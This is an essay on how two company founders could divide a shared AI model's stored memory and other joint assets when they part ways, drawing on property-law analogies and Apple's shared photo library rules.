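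The analogy fails because a house will still be there in two weeks, whereas Hannah could delete the assistant's memory in a minute. Notice could make Felix's position worse by warning her. The agreement should therefore require the founders to save a complete copy on the day of the notice, where neither can alter it, and to stop deleting notes until they have divided them.

A ban on secret copying would deal with a problem like the hidden deed, which let Victor prepare to leave while still benefiting from staying. Without the ban, Felix could likewise collect Hannah's notes for months before announcing his departure. The founders still need backups, so the rule should allow copying that both know about and require an automatic message to the other founder whenever one exports the memory.

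The law of deeds is less helpful here than it seems, because California can make an unrecorded severance ineffective but no rule can make a secret copy stop working. Felix could also photograph the screen without triggering a message. The ban would deter him mostly by giving Hannah a claim for damages if she found out.

Joint memory needs its own rule, and photo sharing provides a working example. According to Apple's *Leave iCloud Shared Photo Library*, a person who leaves can copy either everything or only what they contributed. If the library's creator removes someone, that person automatically receives a copy of everything if they have been a member for more than seven days, and otherwise only their own photos. A similar waiting period would prevent someone from joining a shared assistant for an afternoon to copy two years of work. The automatic copy would also help protect a founder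 who does not control the account.

But people choose which photos to put in a shared library, while an assistant may save a private remark without being asked, so "everything" is too broad for Hannah and Felix. Copying the joint notes also differs from dividing land, which gives each owner a parcel the other lacks. After copying, both founders have the same customer list and can use it to compete, so they may need a promise of confidentiality that lasts after the split.

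Finally, a founder who keeps something that cannot be copied should compensate the other, as a co-owner does in a cotenant buyout. If the founders close the business, only one of them can keep its email address. Suppose they value the address at $5,000 and the account has $600 of prepaid service left. If Hannah keeps both, she owes Felix half their total value, or $2,800.

An appraiser can value a house from sales of similar houses, but there are few comparable sales of a small company's email address. Sealed bids might work better, though they favor the richer founder, as they can in a dispute over a dog. Felix's customers will also keep writing to the old address even after he is paid for it, so Hannah should agree to forward their messages for perhaps six months.

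All these terms are harder to enforce because the founders' agreement binds only Hannah and Felix, not the company that runs the service. By contrast, a court that partitions land has power over the whole property.
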